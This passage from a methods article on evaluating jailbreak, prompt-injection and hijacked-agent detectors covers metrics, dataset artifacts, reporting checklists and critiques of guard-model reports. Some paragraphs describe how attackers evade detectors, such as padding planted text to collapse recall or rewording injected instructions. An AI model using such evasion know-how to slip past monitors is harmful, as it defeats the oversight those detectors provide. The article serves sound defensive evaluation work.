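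A general model's results depend heavily on how the question is worded. Fomin tried four prompts with Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, and recall on hidden instructions ranged from 11% at a false positive rate of 1.4% to 93% at 18.9%. A comparison with a general model should therefore report the exact prompt and preferably test several.

General models can pick up dataset cues too. In an early run of BELLS-O, a small Mistral model caught about 97% of harmful prompts, well ahead of the other systems. Another Mistral model had written the synthetic prompts. After Waibl and colleagues had a different model paraphrase them, the small model's score fell to 94%, while no other system's score changed much. In AgentDrift, the language model that generated the data also reviewed it and rejected 1,494 of the 1,500 hard negatives, usually because they contained suspicious content. But a manual check of 1,200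 sessions found 99.6% correctly labeled.

### When a surface cue is a real signal

A word-count model can score well even on a sound dataset. Slurs are good evidence of harassment, and a detector that ignored them would be worse. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.98 for word-frequency models on toxicity and jailbreaking, and attributes them to distinctive vocabulary such as slurs and typical attack phrases. An operator might also want to block every jailbreak wrapper, whatever request it contains, because few ordinary users write one. For that operator, many of Lakera Guard's false alarms would be correct flags. But the label then has to be "uses a jailbreak technique", and the test set needs harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks but don't use such a technique, such as elaborate requests for fiction.

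Whether a cue is legitimate depends on what the detector is for, but a legitimate cue should predict the same label in datasets that different people built by different methods. The length of tool outputs fails this test. Hijacked sessions have shorter outputs than the negatives in AgentDrift, even at steps unrelated to the attack, but slightly longer outputs in AgentDojo.

Edited examples give more direct evidence. If a harmful prompt still gets a high score without the cue, and a harmless prompt gets a low score with it, the detector is not relying on the cue alone. The cleaned prompts of Wang and colleagues provide the harmless half of this test, which would also need harmful prompts rewritten in a different form.

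It also matters how often the cue occurs in harmless text from outside the dataset. Shire and Kim found that a prompt-injection detector with an F1 above 0.98 on held-out data flagged about a third of harmless security-related prompts from public sources. Adding hard negatives to the training data nearly eliminated false alarms on the prompts they had curated, but not on the public ones. The detectors had apparently learned what the curated hard negatives looked like, so a developer who writes both the training and the test negatives could easily miss the problem.

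Finally, an attacker may be able to remove the cue without weakening the attack. Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters to the planted text in each hijacked AgentDrift session. The combined model's recall fell from 0.771 to 0.033, and the recurrent network's from 0.682 to 0. They measured only the scores, and a complete test would also check whether the longer text still hijacks an agent. AgentDojo's five strings are part of the attack text, so they are a legitimate sign of an attempted attack, but an attacker can avoid them by rewording the instructions. The string "2026" has no connection with hijacking. It is common in AgentDrift's benign training sessions and in those with failed attacks (85%) but never occurs in the hard negatives, which makes sense only as an artifact of the generator.

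## What a report should contain so that readers can check it

Nine items give a reader enough to run nearly all the checks described so far:

| Item | What to publish | Failure it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Class counts | Harmful and harmless examples in each test set | A high F1, precision or AUPRC that comes from prevalence |
| Confusion table | All four counts, at a threshold fixed before the test | Nearly constant output, or a threshold tuned on the test set |
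| ROC and precision-recall curves | Both curves, with the diagonal and a line at π | Random or backwards ranking |
| Likelihood ratios | LR+ and LR− | Verdicts that carry almost no information |
| FPR by type of negative | A rate and a count for each type | A good average that comes from easy negatives |
| Precision at stated prevalences | For example 10%, 1% and 0.1% | Mostly false alarms in live use |
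| Intervals | 95% intervals, resampling related examples together | Luck, or too few harmless examples |
| Trivial row | The same metrics for always-flag and never-flag | A score that takes no skill |
| Surface-baseline row | The same metrics for word counts, length or fixed strings | Reliance on a dataset cue |

Developers should also state how they counted outputs that their software could not use. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 served as the language model in AlignmentCheck, it refused 174 times on AgentDojo, and the monitor counted each refusal as a flag. Abbasi and colleagues found that leaving out the refusals lowers the monitor's FPR there from 0.038 to 0.028.

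### A filled report for an invented detector

Suppose a company announces a jailbreak detector with an F1 of 0.87, a recall of 0.95 and a precision of 0.81. The company fixed the threshold at 0.5 before the test. These are the counts:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 760 | 40 | 800 |
| Harmless, ordinary | 136 | 14 | 150 |
| Harmless, hard negatives | 48 | 2 | 50 |

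Four thresholds give the points for both curves:

| Threshold | Recall | FPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.816 |
| 0.7 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.808 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.805 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.800 |

The ROC curve stays close to the diagonal, and the precision-recall curve stays close to the line at 0.80. The surface baseline in the full report flags every prompt above a certain length. The 95% intervals are in parentheses.

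| | Detector | Always flag | Length rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.872 (0.863–0.880) | 0.889 | 0.867 |
| Recall | 0.95 (0.93–0.96) | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| FPR | 0.92 (0.87–0.95) | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| FPR, ordinary prompts | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| FPR, hard negatives | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| LR+ | 1.03 (0.99–1.08) | 1.00 | 1.29 |
| LR− | 0.63 (0.36–1.09) | undefined | 0.33 |
| AUROC | 0.52 (0.48–0.57) | 0.50 | 0.60 |
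| AUPRC | 0.81 (0.79–0.83) | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Precision at 10% | 0.103 | 0.100 | 0.125 |
| Precision at 1% | 0.0103 | 0.0100 | 0.0128 |
| Precision at 0.1% | 0.00103 | 0.00100 | 0.00129 |

(Never-flag would have an F1 and a recall of 0.)

The detector performs close to chance. Its intervals for LR+, LR− and AUROC all include the chance level, and 40 of the 56 prompts it lets through are harmful. Hard negatives can't explain the false alarms, because the detector also flags 91% of ordinary prompts. At 1% prevalence, a reviewer would read about 97 flagged prompts to find a harmful one, compared with 100 prompts chosen at random.

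Always-flag has the highest F1, followed by the detector and then the length rule. Youden's J reverses this order, at 0.20 for the length rule, 0.03 for the detector and 0 for always-flag. The narrow interval around the F1 shows that the company measured it precisely, but F1 doesn't show whether the detector does better than chance.

### What a reader can rebuild

Papers rarely publish all nine items, but a reader can calculate several of them from others:

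| Missing | Needed | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| FPR | Precision P, recall R and prevalence | R × (1 − P)/P × π/(1 − π) |
| Prevalence | F1, recall and FPR | F1 × FPR / [2R − F1 × (1 + R − FPR)] |
| True positives | F1, accuracy and number of examples N | F1 × (1 − accuracy) × N / [2 × (1 − F1)] |
| Likelihood ratios, precision at any prevalence | Recall and FPR | Formulas in earlier sections |
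| Trivial row | Class counts | Formulas in earlier sections |
| Precision-recall curve | ROC curve and prevalence | Precision at each point |
| Intervals for recall and FPR | The four counts | Binomial interval, if examples are independent |

For the invented detector, the first formula gives an FPR of 0.95 × 0.195/0.805 × 0.8/0.2, or 0.92. A reader who has only the announced precision, rounded to 0.81, can narrow the FPR only to between 0.86 and 0.92.

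*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* includes a test set of 330 responses, 73 of them successful jailbreaks. On this set, an evaluator called JADES had an accuracy of 95.2% and an F1 of 89.3%, which correspond to 16 errors and 67 true positives. JADES therefore missed 6 jailbreaks and raised 10 false alarms, so its FPR is 10/257, or 3.9%, which matches the published value. The evaluator from JailbreakBench had an accuracy of 85.5% on the same set, compared with 77.9% for flagging nothing. Its published F1 of 69.6% corresponds to 55 true positives and 30 false alarms, for an LR+ of 6.5.

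Medical reviewers routinely rebuild missing confusion tables from other published figures. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Pediatric Lung Sound Analysis*, a review of software that detects lung disease in children from lung sounds, did so using class counts, sensitivity (recall) and specificity. Many studies had not published enough data to do this.

Readers can't work out a full curve from a single operating point, the FPR for each type of negative from a pooled FPR, or each dataset's confusion table from an F1 averaged over several datasets. They also can't tell from the results whether the developer fixed the threshold in advance, or how much the scores would vary between training runs. They can run a surface baseline themselves only if the dataset is public.

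### Existing standards

Medical journals have dealt with the same problem for over twenty years. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) lists 30 items that studies of diagnostic tests should report, updating a list from 2003. A version for AI systems, STARD-AI, followed in September 2025 (EQUATOR Network, *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*). *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) covers models that predict a patient's condition or future health. Abbasi and colleagues end their study with seven recommendations for detectors of hijacked agents.

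| | Seven recommendations | STARD 2015 | STARD-AI | TRIPOD+AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Precision at stated attack rates | Follows from the cross-tabulation | Also whether the data match the intended population | Numbers with and without the outcome |
| Cross-tabulated results | No item | Required | Required | No item |
| Threshold | Fixed without test data | Whether pre-specified or exploratory | Whether pre-specified or exploratory | How the developers identified it |
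| Uncertainty | Intervals from the full test pool | Intervals and planned sample size | Intervals and planned sample size | Intervals, also for key subgroups |
| Types of negative | FPR for each | Distribution of other diagnoses | Distribution of other diagnoses | No specific item |
| Trivial or surface baseline | Surface baseline | No item | No item | No item |

STARD's cross-tabulation is the confusion table. *PRIDASE 2024 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies in endodontics*, a related standard for root-canal research, explains that this table lets readers recalculate the prevalence and every published measure of accuracy, and calculate measures that were not published. *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* includes an item on the intended population. This item would be especially useful for guard models, because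 their test sets contain a far higher proportion of harmful content than live traffic does.

None of the three medical standards requires a row of results for a trivial classifier. Readers can calculate that row from a STARD table, which gives the counts of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. A paper could satisfy TRIPOD+AI without reporting those four counts.

One of the seven recommendations is needed for agent monitors but not for other guard models. Abbasi and colleagues recommend reporting tool coverage, the share of tool calls in the test set whose tool also appeared in training. To test the effect of lower coverage, they hid tool names from their detectors at test time. Between full coverage and none, the recurrent network's AUROC dropped from 0.936 to 0.674, and its FPR at the same threshold rose from 0.045 to 0.737. The behavior-only model, which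 doesn't use tool names, stayed at an AUROC of 0.830. Readers need to know the coverage to choose between the two, because the network had the higher AUROC at full coverage and the behavior-only model had the higher AUROC at zero.

A checklist doesn't guarantee good reporting. Bossuyt and colleagues cite evaluations in which papers reported on average only 1.4 more items after the 2003 list came out. *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting* examined 114 papers in *European Radiology* from 2015 and 2019, and fewer than 20% included the cross-tabulation. A conference or leaderboard that refused entries without the four counts would probably improve reporting more than another voluntary list would.

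### Guard-model reports from 2026

Reflection, an AI company, released a guard model in November 2026 that scores user requests and model responses in 14 categories of harm. Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026), in *Iris Content Guard*, describe it and test it on the company's own benchmark. The table compares their report with *HaloGuard 1.0*, which appeared in July:

| Item | Iris Content Guard | HaloGuard 1.0 |
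|---|---|---|
| Class counts | Yes | No |
| Confusion table | A reader can rebuild it | Not for the seven main benchmarks |
| Curves | Area under part of the ROC curve, recall at 5% and 10% FPR | No |
| Likelihood ratios | A reader can calculate them | Only from averages |
| FPR by type of negative | No | By language group |
| Precision at stated prevalences | No | No |
| Intervals | No, but repeated cross-validation | No |
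| Trivial row | A reader can calculate it | Only with class counts from elsewhere |
| Surface-baseline row | No | No |

Iris has nearly the same F1 on requests (88.8%) as on responses (89.0%). The class counts and the numbers of false alarms show that the two results are quite different:

| | Requests | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful / safe | 1,479 / 1,716 | 1,040 / 3,298 |
| Always-flag F1 | 63.3% | 38.7% |
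| False alarms | 199 | 191 |
| True positives (rebuilt) | about 1,340 | about 987 |
| Recall | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| FPR | 0.116 | 0.058 |
| LR+ | 7.8 | 16 |
| Precision at 1% prevalence | 0.07 | 0.14 |

A flag on a response is about twice as strong a piece of evidence as a flag on a request. Precision could be higher in live use than in the last row, because the benchmark deliberately includes harmless gray-area requests. Ovalle and colleagues pool these with clearly harmless requests, so a reader can't work out the false positive rate for each kind. They do warn that the false positive rate may differ on a team's own traffic, and they recommend setting thresholds on a labeled sample of that traffic.

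The report should give the chance level next to its partial ROC area, which covers only false positive rates up to 10% and is rescaled so that a perfect detector gets 1. Random scores would get 0.05, so one competitor, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, does far better than chance on responses with 0.342. Readers used to ordinary AUROCs, where chance is 0.5, would think it does worse than chance.

A surface baseline would be useful here too. Several language models wrote the benchmark's responses, and some of those models had been modified so that they no longer refuse. If the modified models wrote most of the harmful responses, a word-count model might do well by recognizing their style.

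The same report lists 78 harmful and 368 safe responses in XSTest, which supports the earlier suspicion that the *WildGuard* paper swapped the two numbers.

*HaloGuard 1.0* shows what can go wrong without counts. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the abstract gives an average FPR of 3.5%, while a summary table gives 4.7%. The miss rate is 9.6% in one table and 7.7% in another. Correspondingly, the abstract attributes the larger model's advantage over the smaller one to precision rather than recall, while the results section attributes it mainly to fewer missed prompts. Readers could tell which is right if the paper gave the four counts for each benchmark.

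Its breakdown by language, on the other hand, shows a weakness that an average over all languages would have hidden. On prompts in Indian languages and Nepali, the same model has an F1 of 67.0%, a miss rate of 9.3% and an FPR of 60.7%. The formula for prevalence gives 43%, so a classifier that flagged every prompt would have an F1 of about 60%. The model's LR+ is only 1.5.

Two other reports handle individual items well. *ExpGuard* gives recall at a false-positive rate of 1% and marks the result as undefined for HarmBench, whose prompts are all harmful. On one public benchmark, the guard model Aegis-Guard-D catches 1.5% of harmful prompts at that rate, barely above the 1% expected by chance. *Exstill* publishes false-positive rates next to F1. Its 4-billion-parameter guard comes within a point of Qwen3Guard's F1 and raises fewer than half as many false positives on one measure. However, the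 F1 averages in *Exstill* depend on a reading chosen separately for each benchmark.

### Confidential traffic, secret thresholds and one number to rank by

None of the nine items requires publishing a prompt, so companies can keep the private conversations in their test data confidential. Hu released the item IDs, labels, verdicts and confidence scores for Safety-Flag without the text, which researchers can get from the original datasets. IDs from private traffic would be useless to outsiders, but counts and rates would still be informative. A company that doesn't want to disclose how much harmful traffic it receives can publish precision at several assumed prevalences. Checking the labels and whether the sample resembles the traffic would still require an auditor with access to the data.

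Thresholds can stay secret as well, because readers need only the recall and FPR that a threshold produces. Developers can prove that they chose the threshold before the test by first publishing a cryptographic hash of their settings, a short code that they could not produce later from different settings. Abbasi and colleagues registered their plan for testing AlignmentCheck this way before making any calls to it. The hashed text should include random characters, or an attacker could find the threshold by trying every plausible value.

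Recall by attack type is riskier to publish because, as Hu acknowledges, it could help an attacker find a moderator that misses a particular kind of harm. A developer might reasonably delay publishing a weakness until it has a fix. Waiting helps less when the classifier has open weights, because attackers can run the same test themselves.

Buyers and people who run leaderboards also want one number to rank classifiers by, and long tables are hard to compare, but the ranking depends on the conditions. When classifying requests, Iris and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash are 0.3 points apart on F1. If each may flag at most 5% of safe requests, Iris catches 78.6% of harmful ones and DeepSeek 46.6%. At a limit of 10%, the gap shrinks to 1.3 points. Ovalle and colleagues explain that a reasoning model's scores tend to cluster near 0 or 1, so a stricter threshold discards many correct flags at once.

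A ranking can still use one number if it states the conditions and links to the counts. NIST's normalized cost is a good candidate. Lower is better, and the better trivial classifier scores 1. If prevalence is 1% and a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the invented detector scores 9.2. Under the same conditions, Iris at its default threshold scores 0.62 on responses but 1.24 on requests, which is worse than never flagging a request. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, Iris's score on requests falls to 0.32.
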